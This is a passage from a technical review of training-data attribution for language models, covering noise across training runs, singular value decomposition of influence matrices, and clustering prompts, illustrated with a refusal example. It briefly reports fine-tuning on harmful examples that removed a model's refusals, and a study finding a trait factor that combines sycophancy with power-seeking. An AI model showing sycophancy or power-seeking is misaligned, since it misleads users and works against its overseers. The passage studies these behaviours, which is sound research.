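With 50 prompts, a noise correlation of only 0.1 between prompts raises the standard error from 0.14 to 0.34, so the effect of 0.5 is just 1.5 standard errors from zero. Adding prompts doesn't help much, because the standard error never falls below √0.1, or 0.32. Correlated noise also raises the retained share, to about 11% for pure noise with 100 prompts and the same correlation.

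Errors in a document's scores are probably correlated across prompts, because the scores all depend on the same estimate of how the parameters respond to that document. An error in this estimate affects each prompt's score through the prompt's gradient, so prompts with similar gradients get similar errors. If the explosives prompts have similar gradients, chance variation in training can make a document seem to raise refusal on all of them. An error that is the same on every prompt matters less when looking for reversals, because it cancels when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. Errors that differ between groups don't cancel, and they can look exactly like a real reversal.

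### Checking against a second training run

A second training run gives each score a fresh error. Write A_ij and B_ij for the scores of document j on prompt i in the two runs, each equal to a true value S_ij plus an error. If the errors average zero and are independent between runs, then on average

```
A_ij · A_ij  =  S_ij² + noise variance
A_ij · B_ij  =  S_ij²
```

Multiplying matching scores from two runs avoids the noise variance that squaring a score from one run always adds. In the example, squared scores average 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from real effects, while the products average 0.25. A single product is very noisy and may be negative. The sum over the document's 100 prompts has an expected value of 25 and a standard deviation of about 12, so getting a reliable total requires summing over many documents.

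The same method corrects the retained share. If a_j and b_j are document j's averaged scores in the two runs and k is the number of prompts, the corrected share is

```
Σ_j k·a_j·b_j  /  Σ_ij A_ij·B_ij
```

With pure noise, both sums are zero on average and their ratio is meaningless, so the share is worth reporting only if the lower sum is clearly positive.

The full check has four steps:

1. Train the model twice from the same data, with different random seeds and data orders. Sample new completions for each model and compute both matrices with the same estimator, prompts and documents.
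2. Multiply matching entries and add up the products.
3. Shuffle the documents in the second matrix, add up the products again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The real total should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones.
4. Use only the first run to choose groups of prompts and the documents that seem to reverse between them. Then calculate the same documents' group means in the second run.

The shuffle in step 3 should move whole columns. Shuffling every row separately would destroy the correlations between prompts, so the shuffled totals would vary too little and the test would be too easy to pass. It is better to swap documents only with others of similar length and origin, since those properties can affect the size of the scores. If a row's scores are mostly positive, its shuffled products will be too, so the shuffled totals also reflect how much of the agreement comes from such general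 tendencies.

A total well above the shuffled ones shows that some influence is reproducible, but that influence may have the same sign on every prompt. Only step 4 tests for reversals. If the groups from the first run reflect only noise, their means will be near zero in the second run, whereas a real reversal should still give one group a positive mean and the other a negative mean.

Grouping the prompts by the signs of one document's scores would lose most of the signal. In the example, the prompts with positive scores in the first run would include many from the wrong half, so their expected mean in the second run would be 0.19 instead of 0.5. Grouping by the scores of many documents, or by the prompts' subject, can avoid much of this loss.

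Error bars from a single run are a poor substitute for this check. In his experiment with the planted answer, Nautiyal measured how often a gradient method ranked a response containing the answer above one without it, after adjusting for fluency. Chance is 0.5, and three runs with identical settings gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63. The second run's 95% interval, 0.55 to 0.70, excluded chance. But when he scored a new sample of responses from the same trained model, the result fell to 0.53, and the interval included chance.

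Quirke and colleagues suggest averaging over several runs, which makes individual scores more reliable. Averaging over four runs would halve the standard deviation of the noise in the worked example, and a single entry would have the right sign 84% of the time instead of 69%. Several checkpoints from one run are less useful, because they share a starting point and most of their training.

Two runs can also give the same wrong answer. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that the cosine between gradients was among the most stable methods, with a correlation of 0.96 between runs, but among the worst at finding deliberately corrupted training examples. In a study of models that make predictions from tables, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) notes that two estimators can each give reproducible results and still differ on which training tasks matter. The two-run check removes errors that change between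 runs, but to find errors that the estimator makes every time, researchers have to remove documents and retrain.

### The trained model as a random draw

If training is random, the true value S_ij needs a definition. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset, so removing a document changes the distribution. The document's mean influence is the change in the average measurement over training runs when it is removed. The product of two runs estimates this quantity. They also define influence on the variance, and a measure based on the distance between the full distributions with and without the document.

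In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A document might similarly raise refusal on a prompt in half of all runs and lower it in the other half. Its mean influence across runs would be zero, but the matrix from any one run would show a clear effect. If the sign differed between prompts, that matrix would also show a reversal, and a second run might show the opposite reversal.

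Panda and colleagues give a related example with two training points. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the other raises it by 1 percentage point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The mean effects are equal, but someone who plans to retrain once would prefer to remove the first. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish models trained with a point from those trained without it. Their method estimates this in a single run by treating the training steps as repeated samples. This saves compute but doesn't sample different starting points.

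The distributional view also changes how to interpret a failed retraining test. Researchers have often found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a flawed estimator may not be the cause, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of results across training runs. For example, if removal shifts a measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs, detecting the shift at two standard errors takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

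Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise directly for small image classifiers. They retrained without each training image in turn, repeated this from ten random starting points, and tested whether each training image's effect on each test image differed from zero. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average p-value over 250,000 training-test pairs was 0.69, while noise alone would give about 0.5 or more. On an easier task with three handwritten digits, the average was 0.33. When they fixed the starting point and varied only the order of the data, the average fell to 0.49 for CIFAR-10 and 0.025 for the digits. Some pairs did have consistent effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those.

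### How reliable single prompts have been

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on larger language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, with discouraging results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the highest-ranked training example for each harmful answer was harmful too. Gradient-based methods were right 82% to 95% of the time when half the data was harmful, but when 8% was harmful, they were right at most 7% of the time for Llama 2 and 21% for Mistral. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts gave the right answer at least 96% of the time. The lowest gradient-based result for Llama 2 was 0.1%, far below the 8% expected from random guessing, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

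Li and colleagues blamed approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence itself. On the last point, they observed that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because an influence score depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size.

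Their point about approximation has held up better. They argued that the usual damping makes the inverse Hessian nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so the Hessian-based methods they tested reduced to comparing gradients. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) later found that better Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task. The career-advice experiments also showed that averaged scores can be useful. But the low LDS of EK-FAC and TrackStar on GPT-2 suggests that methods needing less compute than MAGIC still produce poor individual rows.

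In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported a more controlled test on GPT-2-type models trained from scratch. They found every sentence they could with a certain grammatical feature, trained one model with those sentences included and another with them removed, and kept the queries that only the first model got right. For each query, they compared a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", with a nearly identical wrong one. They ranked the training sentences by the difference between each one's influence on the correct sentence and its influence on the wrong one.

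On average, the removed sentences had a larger difference than the others in most combinations of feature, estimator and training-set size. Results for single queries were much less consistent. For the largest model, 86% of the best estimator's top ten sentences were relevant for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% were relevant for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". The share was at most 51% for two other grammatical features and at most 35% for facts. A plain keyword search found relevant sentences every time for reflexive pronouns.

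Even when this percentage is low, some of the remaining sentences may not be errors. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The study used one random seed for each model size, so it doesn't show which rankings would recur in another run. Its top-ten lists, like the tail-patch score, don't test negative scores.

Grouping documents, like grouping prompts, can reduce noise. *From Behavior to Provenance* compared rankings across random seeds and checkpoints. The stability score for influence functions was 0.85 for individual training tasks and 0.91 for groups of tasks from the same generating process. Signs may also be more stable than rankings. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fitted weights for 75 features to different samples of 2,000 prompts. The signs agreed for 77% to 80% of the features, while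 the features shared by two top-five lists made up 25% to 67% of all the features on either list.

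## How few patterns explain the matrix

An influence matrix with 100 prompts and 100,000 documents has ten million entries, too many to read one at a time, but it may still have a simple structure. If thousands of documents all raise refusal on one group of prompts and lower it on another, one set of prompt weights and one set of document weights can describe their effects. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such sets of weights and measures how much of the matrix they account for.

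### Two patterns in the refusal example

The SVD writes the influence matrix as a sum of patterns:

```
Y  =  σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ  +  σ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ  +  …
```

In each pattern, u holds a weight for every prompt, v holds a weight for every document, and the singular value σ gives the pattern's size. The pattern adds σ × (prompt weight) × (document weight) to each score. The squared weights in u add up to 1, as do those in v. The u vectors of different patterns are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), and so are the v vectors. Each pattern therefore accounts for σ² of the total squared influence. The first pattern accounts for as much as any single pattern can, and the first r patterns give the best rank-r approximation.

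The earlier matrix of four refusal prompts and four documents has two patterns:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 8.26 | 2.78 |
| P1 and P2 (explosives), each | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| P3 and P4 (medicines), each | −0.47 | 0.53 |
| Document 1 | 0.97 | −0.19 |
| Document 2 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

The squared singular values are 68.3 and 7.7, so the first pattern accounts for 90% of their total, 76. It gives the explosives prompts and the medical prompts opposite signs, and most of its document weight falls on document 1, whose score changes sign between the two groups. The second pattern weights all four prompts about equally and mostly describes documents 2 and 4. The first pattern contributes 8.26 × 0.53 × 0.97, or about 4.25, to document 1's score on P1, and the second contributes 2.78 × 0.47 × (−0.19), or about −0.25. These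 add up to 4, the score in the matrix.

An average weights prompts too, but always equally. Scaled to length 1, its weights in the example are 0.5 for every prompt. If c is the cosine between these equal weights and a pattern's prompt weights, the retained share is

```
(σ₁²·c₁² + σ₂²·c₂² + …)  /  (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
```

Here c₁ is 0.066 and c₂ is 0.998. The average keeps 0.3 out of the first pattern's 68.3 and nearly all of the second pattern's 7.7, which gives the same 8 out of 76 as before. It misses almost all of the larger pattern because it captures only one fixed direction, and the larger pattern is almost at right angles to that direction.

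Even a very simple matrix can have a useless average. If it has a single pattern whose prompt weights add up to zero, every document's averaged score is zero.

### Estimating many rows from fewer replays

An exact SVD needs the whole matrix, and computing that matrix with exact metagradients takes one replay per row. Since a replay can also return a weighted sum of rows, Chen and colleagues asked how well they could estimate k rows from B replays, with B smaller than k.

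In the refusal example, a replay with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 returns the row (16, 0, 0, 4). The next step approximates each row of the matrix by the nearest multiple of this one. The multiplier is the dot product of the two rows divided by 272, the squared length of (16, 0, 0, 4). The dot product is 72 for P1, which gives (4.24, 0, 0, 1.06), and −64 for P3, which gives (−3.76, 0, 0, −0.94). These approximations capture 68.24 of the squared influence, compared with 68.27 for the best possible single pattern.

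Gunn observed that forward differentiation can give the dot products without computing the unmeasured rows. If every document gets extra weight in proportion to its entry in the measured row, one forward pass gives the dot products for all prompts, so each measurement takes one replay and one forward pass. After B measurements, the method approximates each row by the nearest weighted sum of the B measured rows.

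The remaining choice is which combinations of prompts to measure. The first algorithm, MAGE, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the measurement on each prompt, then the dot product between every pair of gradients.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this k × k table. The first is the set of prompt weights, scaled to length 1, that gives the longest combined gradient. Each later one gives the longest combined gradient among weights orthogonal to those before it.
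3. Measure the first B of these combinations in order.

MAGE thus assumes that combinations with long gradients also have long rows in the influence matrix. This holds if the training run responds about equally strongly in all directions the gradients cover.

The second algorithm, SPELL, tries to treat all prompts equally. Ideally it would scale every row to the same length first, but it doesn't know the lengths, so it estimates them as it goes:

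1. Follow MAGE for the first tenth of the replays, or for the first ten if that is more.
2. Estimate each row's length from the part measured so far. Raise the lowest estimates to the tenth percentile, so that a badly underestimated row cannot dominate the next measurement.
3. Remove what earlier replays have covered from the table of gradient dot products, divide by the estimated lengths, and measure the leading eigenvector's combination, with its weights divided by the same lengths.
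4. Update the estimates and repeat from step 2.

Chen and colleagues tested both on ResNet-9, a 10-million-parameter image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 chunks of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Each row described the loss on one test image for the classifier, or on the single token after a held-out passage for the language model. The results below are for 500 prompts and 100 replays, averaged over ten image classifiers and four language models. Relative error is the length of the error matrix divided by the length of the exact matrix, and the LDS comes from removing a random 1% of the training data.

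| | Images, relative error | Images, LDS | Stories, relative error | Stories, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MAGE's replays without forward passes | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 100 single prompts | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Best rank-100 approximation | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
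| Best rank-100 approximation of equal-length rows | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Exact matrix | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

The two "best" approximations need the exact matrix, so they are included only for comparison. Squaring the relative error gives the share of squared influence that an approximation misses. The best 100 patterns therefore capture about 98% of the image matrix and 74% of the story matrix, and MAGE comes close to both figures without using either matrix. With 50 replays, MAGE's errors were 0.49 and 0.70, while SPELL had the best LDS of the practical methods, at 0.34 and 0.39. SPELL also had the best LDS of these methods in every test with at least one replay for every five prompts.

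The LDS column for images conflicts with the idea that the matrix is simple. An approximation that captures 98% of the squared influence predicts the results of retraining with an LDS of only 0.34, compared with 0.91 for the exact scores.

### Long rows make a matrix look simple

This happens because row lengths vary enormously, as described earlier, so a quarter of the prompts account for most of the squared influence. An approximation can fit only those rows and still have a tiny relative error.

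A few patterns can explain most of the matrix even when the prompts have nothing in common. Suppose each of 100 prompts depends on a single, different document, with a score of 10 for ten of the prompts and 1 for the other ninety. The squared scores sum to 1,090, and ten patterns capture 1,000 of that, or 92%. But each of those patterns describes only one prompt and one document. If the rows are first scaled to equal length, ten patterns capture only 10%.

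Chen and colleagues show the effect by sorting prompts into quarters by row length. These LDS figures come from larger tests, with 500 replays for 1,000 images and 300 replays for 600 story prompts:

| | Shortest rows | Second quarter | Third quarter | Longest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, MAGE | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Images, SPELL | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Images, exact | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
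| Stories, MAGE | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stories, SPELL | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Stories, exact | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MAGE's relative error for the image matrix was 0.0045 in this test, so it missed about 0.002% of the squared influence. Its error on a single row averaged 45% of that row's length. The exact scores show that the part MAGE misses is real signal.

With all rows scaled to equal length, the best 100 patterns for 500 prompts reach an LDS of 0.52 for images and 0.61 for stories. These scores are partly due to the number of patterns used. Even if the 500 rows had nothing in common, 100 well-spread patterns could capture a fifth of each row's squared length. Each approximate row would then have a correlation of √0.2, or about 0.45, with the exact one, giving an LDS of roughly 0.41 for images and 0.45 for stories. The measured scores are higher, so the prompts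 do share influences, but not nearly enough for a handful of patterns to describe them all.

The test with 100 single prompts, which computes 100 rows exactly and approximates the other 400 from them, supports the same conclusion. If the exact rows have a typical LDS, the other 400 have an average LDS of only about 0.20 for images and 0.27 for stories. Every method also did worse when Chen and colleagues added prompts but kept the number of replays at 50, as one would expect if new prompts keep adding new patterns.

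Ilyas and colleagues found even less concentration in their datamodels for CIFAR-10. They scaled each row to equal length and applied principal component analysis, which subtracts the average row and then computes an SVD. The first 500 patterns explained only half the variance, whereas ten were enough to explain 90% of the variance in a network's final-layer features. With the average row removed, the datamodel figure describes only the differences between rows. Error in the fitted weights probably also adds to the number of patterns.

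Whether to scale the rows depends on what their length means. If the scores measure the probability of refusal, a short row means that the documents hardly affect refusal on that prompt, so the prompt can reasonably count for little. If the scores measure loss, a row can be short just because the model was already confident. Reporting the singular values with and without scaling shows how much of the apparent simplicity depends on scaling.

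### Why prompts might share influences

Every row of the influence matrix is a prompt's gradient multiplied by the same matrix of parameter responses. If all the prompt gradients are weighted sums of ten gradients, the rows are weighted sums of ten rows, and the influence matrix has at most ten patterns. Refusals often use similar wording, so their gradients may well be similar.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for a single disposition. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, after which it complied with 95% of harmful requests. Training it further on one general refusal, repeated for ten epochs, reduced that rate to zero. One document raised refusal across a set of harmful prompts, much like the second pattern in the refusal example.

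To explain this, Zhang and colleagues applied an SVD to each layer's gradient for one refusal example. In four models, the top 20 patterns accounted for 86% to 95% of the squared gradient. This is a different kind of low rank, because it describes one layer's parameters for one example and doesn't compare prompts. It is also partly automatic, since a linear layer's gradient can't have more patterns than the text has tokens.

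The overlap between the directions covered by a single example's gradient and those covered by the average gradient of 256 refusals was 0.84 to 0.94 for two general refusals. That fits the idea of shared gradients, but the measure ignores signs and can be high simply because the average gradient covers many directions. It therefore doesn't show that refusal on different prompts depends on the same documents.

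Prompts with different gradients can still have similar rows if training mostly moves the parameters in a few directions. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) measured a related table. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and recorded how much worse each fine-tuned version predicted 141,876 documents from the original training data. They did similar experiments with other models. For the OLMo models, one pattern explained more than half the variation in forgetting, and three together explained about 69% or more.

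These patterns also helped predict new rows. For a task left out of the analysis, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 training examples and used the other tasks to predict which of the remaining examples the model would forget. In one test, their predictions had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 58, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. But the similarity between task and document gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with actual forgetting. Measured effects can therefore follow simple patterns even when gradient similarity barely predicts individual entries.

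Forgetting is a different quantity from influence, and tasks that cause a lot of forgetting may dominate the table, as long rows do. The number of patterns also varied between models. On a common set of 19 tasks, three patterns explained more than 88% for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for the newer OLMo2. A result from a small or old model may therefore underestimate the number of patterns in a current one.

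Some estimators create low rank themselves, as TRAK does through its random projections. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a formula for TRAK in which each row of the matrix is a weighted sum of fixed rows, one for each projection. With 50 projections, a matrix for 500 prompts has at most 50 patterns, whatever the data. Averaging over several models raises this limit, and setting small scores to zero removes it. Tong and colleagues also show that compression can change the exact ranking of training examples, although it still separates strong influences from weak ones. A researcher who finds few patterns in compressed scores should check whether the number of projections explains the result.

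### Patterns and causes

Naming each pattern, for example "caution about weapons", and treating it as a separate cause of the behaviour can lead to false conclusions. In the refusal example, pattern 1 has a weight of 0.26 for document 4 and a negative weight for the medical prompts. On its own, it gives document 4 a score of about −1 on P3 and P4, which would wrongly suggest that the document's effect reverses and it lowers refusal there. The true score is zero because pattern 2 adds about +1.

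Two patterns describe the same matrix more naturally. One, (4, 1, 0, 2), applies only to the explosives prompts, and the other, (−4, 1, 0, 0), applies only to the medical ones. Together they rebuild the matrix exactly. The SVD can't return them because any two of its patterns must have a cosine of zero, and these two have a cosine of −0.79. If two real sources of refusal draw on overlapping documents, the SVD will mix them in the same way.

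There are infinitely many such descriptions. If A holds the prompt weights and B the document weights, then for any invertible matrix R,

```
Y  =  A·B  =  (A·R)·(R⁻¹·B)
```

Different sets of patterns can fit the matrix equally well. The SVD gives one set because it requires the patterns to be orthogonal and ordered by size, which is a mathematical convention, not a fact about training. Researchers in other fields face the same ambiguity. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) proves that rotating a model's hidden factors leaves its fit unchanged if the loadings change to match. In biology, *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) concludes that tying factors to named gene regulators requires outside information.

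For an influence matrix, that information can come from the texts and from retraining. *ModelDiff* (2022), which compares learning algorithms through their datamodels, interprets each pattern from the test examples with the most positive and most negative weights. Ilyas and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and found that images at the same end usually shared a visible feature, such as pose or colour. Images at opposite ends often had the same label but differed in that feature, or had different labels but shared it.

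They then tested three patterns, chosen at random from the first 50, by removing training images and retraining. Removing the images with the most positive weights in a pattern made the classifier less confident of the correct label on the 100 test images at the positive end, and more confident on the 100 at the negative end. Removing the images with the most negative weights did the opposite. The average over the whole test set hardly changed. Retraining therefore confirmed that the removed images had opposite effects on different test images, even though the averaged score would have suggested that they didn't matter.

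This shows that the patterns predict what happens when their main documents are removed together, but another rotation might have passed the same test. Gunn points out that the effect of removing many similar documents can be harder to predict than the effect of removing random ones, because the individual effects may not add together. Ilyas and colleagues predicted the effects of such removals accurately, but retraining is needed to check whether the same is true for language-model documents.

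### How many patterns to keep

A common rule is to keep enough patterns to explain 90% of the squared influence, but it works badly on noisy scores. For 100 prompts and 100,000 documents, a matrix of independent noise has 100 patterns that each explain between about 0.94% and 1.06% of the total, so the rule would keep around 90 meaningless patterns.

Noise could also hide how important a small first pattern is. Suppose 1,000 of the documents have opposite effects on the same two groups of 50 prompts, with true scores of +0.5 on one group and −0.5 on the other, and every score has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Standard results on noisy matrices imply that the first pattern would hold only about 1.25% of the squared influence, but this is clearly more than noise alone would produce. Its prompt weights would match the true grouping almost perfectly, with a cosine of about 0.99, but its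 document weights would have a cosine of only about 0.44 with the true ones. The SVD can therefore find the groups of prompts reliably and still be a poor guide to which documents are responsible.

Parallel analysis compares the real singular values with those of shuffled data. The researcher shuffles the scores across documents separately within each row, which keeps each prompt's scores but removes anything the prompts have in common. After many shuffles, the researcher keeps the patterns whose singular values exceed nearly all the shuffled values in the same position. Shuffling preserves row lengths, so the researcher won't mistake the effect of a few long rows for shared influence.

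*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) applied parallel analysis to a table of behavioural traits measured in 73 to 89 modified versions of each of three language models. The analysis suggested three factors for two of the models. After a rotation that favours a few large weights per factor, all three factors had a similarity of at least 0.92 across the models, while random data rarely exceeded 0.58. One factor combined sycophancy with power-seeking. The table contains no training documents, so it doesn't show where these traits come from. But parallel analysis and the comparison of factors across models would both suit an influence matrix.

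Parallel analysis cannot recognise errors that several prompts share. Correlated errors like those described earlier can produce a large pattern from noise alone, and the shuffle removes that correlation from the comparison. A second training run is a better test. Take a pattern's prompt weights u and document weights v from the first run, and use them to add up the second run's scores B:

```
Σ_ij  u_i · B_ij · v_j
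```

This sum is zero on average if the pattern came only from errors specific to the first run, and should be clearly positive if the pattern is real and recurs.

Individual document weights may be too unstable for this test. Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between runs on the ranking of text blocks, but they did find agreement on which kinds of text had large effects. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. Adding up document weights by source before comparing runs could therefore reveal a pattern that single documents don't show. But because these kinds of text were common at both extremes, the result doesn't show that the direction of their effects is also consistent between runs.

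No one has yet measured how many patterns one disposition needs. Chen and colleagues used general test images and story passages. Prompts that all test refusal or flattery could share much more, or could split into several unrelated groups. A researcher can find out without computing every row exactly, by finding the first ten patterns from most of the prompts, computing exact rows for perhaps 20 others, and checking how much of each new row's squared length those patterns capture. Ten random directions among 100,000 documents would capture about 0.01%. If the ten patterns capture most of the squared length, new prompts about the disposition depend largely on influences that the first prompts already revealed.

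## Grouping prompts and documents that go together

Even when an influence matrix has only a few patterns, each pattern is hard to read because it gives a weight to every prompt and every document. Groups are easier to use. If researchers group prompts with similar rows and average within each group, opposite effects in different groups no longer cancel. In the refusal example, averaging the explosives prompts (P1 and P2) separately from the medical prompts (P3 and P4) would preserve all the information in the matrix.

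### Measuring how similar two prompts are

The cosine between two rows is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The rows for P1 and P2 are both (4, 1, 0, 2), so their cosine is 1. The row for P3 is (−4, 1, 0, 0), which gives

```
cosine(P1, P3)  =  (−16 + 1 + 0 + 0) / (√21 · √17)  =  −0.79
```

A cosine of 1 means that the same documents affect both prompts in the same proportions. A strongly negative cosine means that the documents that influence both prompts mostly affect them in opposite directions. A cosine near zero usually means that the prompts depend on different documents, but it can also mean that some shared documents affect the prompts in the same direction and others in opposite directions, so their contributions cancel. Squaring the cosine or taking its absolute value would remove the sign and make P1 and P3 look similar, although document 1 has opposite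 effects on them.

Euclidean distance also depends on the lengths of the rows. It is 0 between P1 and P2 and 8.2 between P1 and P3. Two prompts on which the model is less sensitive might have the same rows as P1 and P3, scaled down to a tenth of the length. The distance between these short rows is 0.8, while the distance between P1 and its shorter version is 4.1. Grouping by distance would therefore put the two short rows together, even though they point in nearly opposite directions.

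The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine depends on what row length means, as does the choice of whether to scale rows before an SVD. Euclidean distance suits scores that measure the probability of refusal, and cosine is safer for scores that measure loss. For rows of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two measures rank pairs in the same order.

Independent noise pulls the cosine between two prompts' rows towards zero. If noise accounts for 80% of each row's squared length, two prompts with identical true rows will have a cosine of about 0.2. With 100,000 documents, a cosine of 0.2 can still be far above chance, so a fixed cutoff such as 0.5 could miss real groups.

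### Spectral clustering of datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 photographs by the training images they depend on. They treated each photograph's row of datamodel weights as a description of it, which they call a datamodel embedding. They then measured the similarity between every pair of embeddings with

```
similarity(i, j)  =  exp(−‖row_i − row_j‖² / 2σ²)
```

This similarity is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as the rows move apart, at a rate set by σ. Spectral clustering treats the similarities as link weights in a network and looks for a way to split the network into a chosen number of groups while cutting as little total weight as possible. With σ = 4 in the refusal example, the links within each pair of prompts have weight 1 and the links between pairs have weight 0.12. Separating the explosives prompts from the medical ones cuts a total weight of 0.48, whereas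 separating P1 from the other three prompts cuts 1.24.

Ilyas and colleagues clustered each CIFAR-10 class separately so that the groups could not just reproduce the class labels. Images in the same group shared distinctive visual features. The evidence is six random images from each of the tightest groups, which don't show how similar the images in the looser groups are.

The groups also depend on how much of the data each network was trained on. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. If every network trains on most of the data, its training set will always include other images of such planes, so no single image seems to matter. If the networks train on small subsets, some subsets will contain few of these images, and the datamodel will spread weight over all the images of such planes. So datamodels fitted to small subsets reveal dependence on large groups of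 images, while those fitted to large subsets are better at finding dependence on a few particular images. The groups shown came from networks trained on 20% of the data. Influence functions describe a tiny change to the full dataset, so they may understate the importance of documents that have many near-copies.

### Clustering influence embeddings

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method for finding test examples that a classifier gets wrong for the same reason. The paper defines this reason in terms of the training data. A test example's influence explanation lists every training example's influence on the loss for that test example, and it forms one row of an influence matrix. A group of test examples is coherent if its rows are close together in Euclidean distance.

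Each row is as long as the training set, so InfEmbed replaces it with a much shorter list. It approximates the inverse Hessian as M·λ⁻¹·Mᵀ, where the columns of M are the directions in which the loss curves most and λ holds the curvature in each. The influence embedding of an example z is

```
μ(z)  =  λ^(−1/2) · Mᵀ · ∇L(z)
```

The approximate influence score is then the dot product of the training example's and test example's embeddings. Wang and colleagues used 100 directions, so each embedding has only 100 numbers. The approximation leaves out directions in which the loss is nearly flat, although the exact inverse Hessian enlarges those directions most.

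Test examples with similar embeddings also have similar rows. Let E_i and E_j be the rows of two test examples, and z'_n the nth training example. The two rows differ in entry n by the dot product of μ(z'_n) and μ_i − μ_j. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so squaring and adding up gives

```
‖E_i − E_j‖²  ≤  C · ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²,    where C = Σ_n ‖μ(z'_n)‖²
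```

This lemma justifies applying k-means to the embeddings. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. This reduces the squared distances within groups. By the lemma, it also lowers an upper bound on the squared distances between full rows.

The converse of the lemma does not hold, because two examples can have similar rows but distant embeddings if their embeddings differ only in directions that hardly occur among the training examples. Multiplying every embedding by the square root of the 100 × 100 matrix Σ μ(z'_n)·μ(z'_n)ᵀ would make the distances between embeddings equal those between rows. Researchers who already have the full matrix of attribution scores for a few hundred prompts can skip the embeddings and cluster the rows directly.

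Choosing K in advance is difficult, so Wang and colleagues also offer a version that uses a rule instead, such as "at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy". It splits the examples into three groups with k-means, keeps any group that satisfies the rule, discards any that is too small, and splits the rest again. For a disposition, the rule could require a minimum number of prompts and a minimum average cosine between their rows.

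Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models with known faults. Their training data had too few examples of one class, a misleading correlation, or wrong labels. The table shows what share of the top ten examples in the discovered group belonged to the true group. Domino, the comparison method, groups examples using features from a separately trained model.

| Data and fault | Domino | InfEmbed |
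|---|---|---|
| Natural images, rare class | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Natural images, misleading correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Natural images, wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Medical images, rare class | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Medical images, misleading correlation | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Medical images, wrong labels | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Medical time series, rare class | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Medical time series, misleading correlation | 0.55 | 0.65 |
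| Medical time series, wrong labels | 0.90 | 0.81 |

On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best alternative, but its false discovery rate was higher, at 15% compared with 7%. When two other clustering algorithms replaced k-means, InfEmbed found 92% and 89% of the weaknesses, so the result depended little on the choice of algorithm.

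The clearest link to training data came from an experiment on bone X-rays. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one age group, then trained a classifier to predict age group. They left the test images unaltered, and InfEmbed found a cluster of misclassified test images from that age group. About 80% of the training images with the most harmful influence on that cluster had been altered.

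In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one group combined misclassified images of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The images with the most harmful influence all contained a clock hand, which can look like a snake. A person sorting errors by subject probably wouldn't put these together. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues looked for the harmful images in the test set, so they didn't trace the errors to training images.

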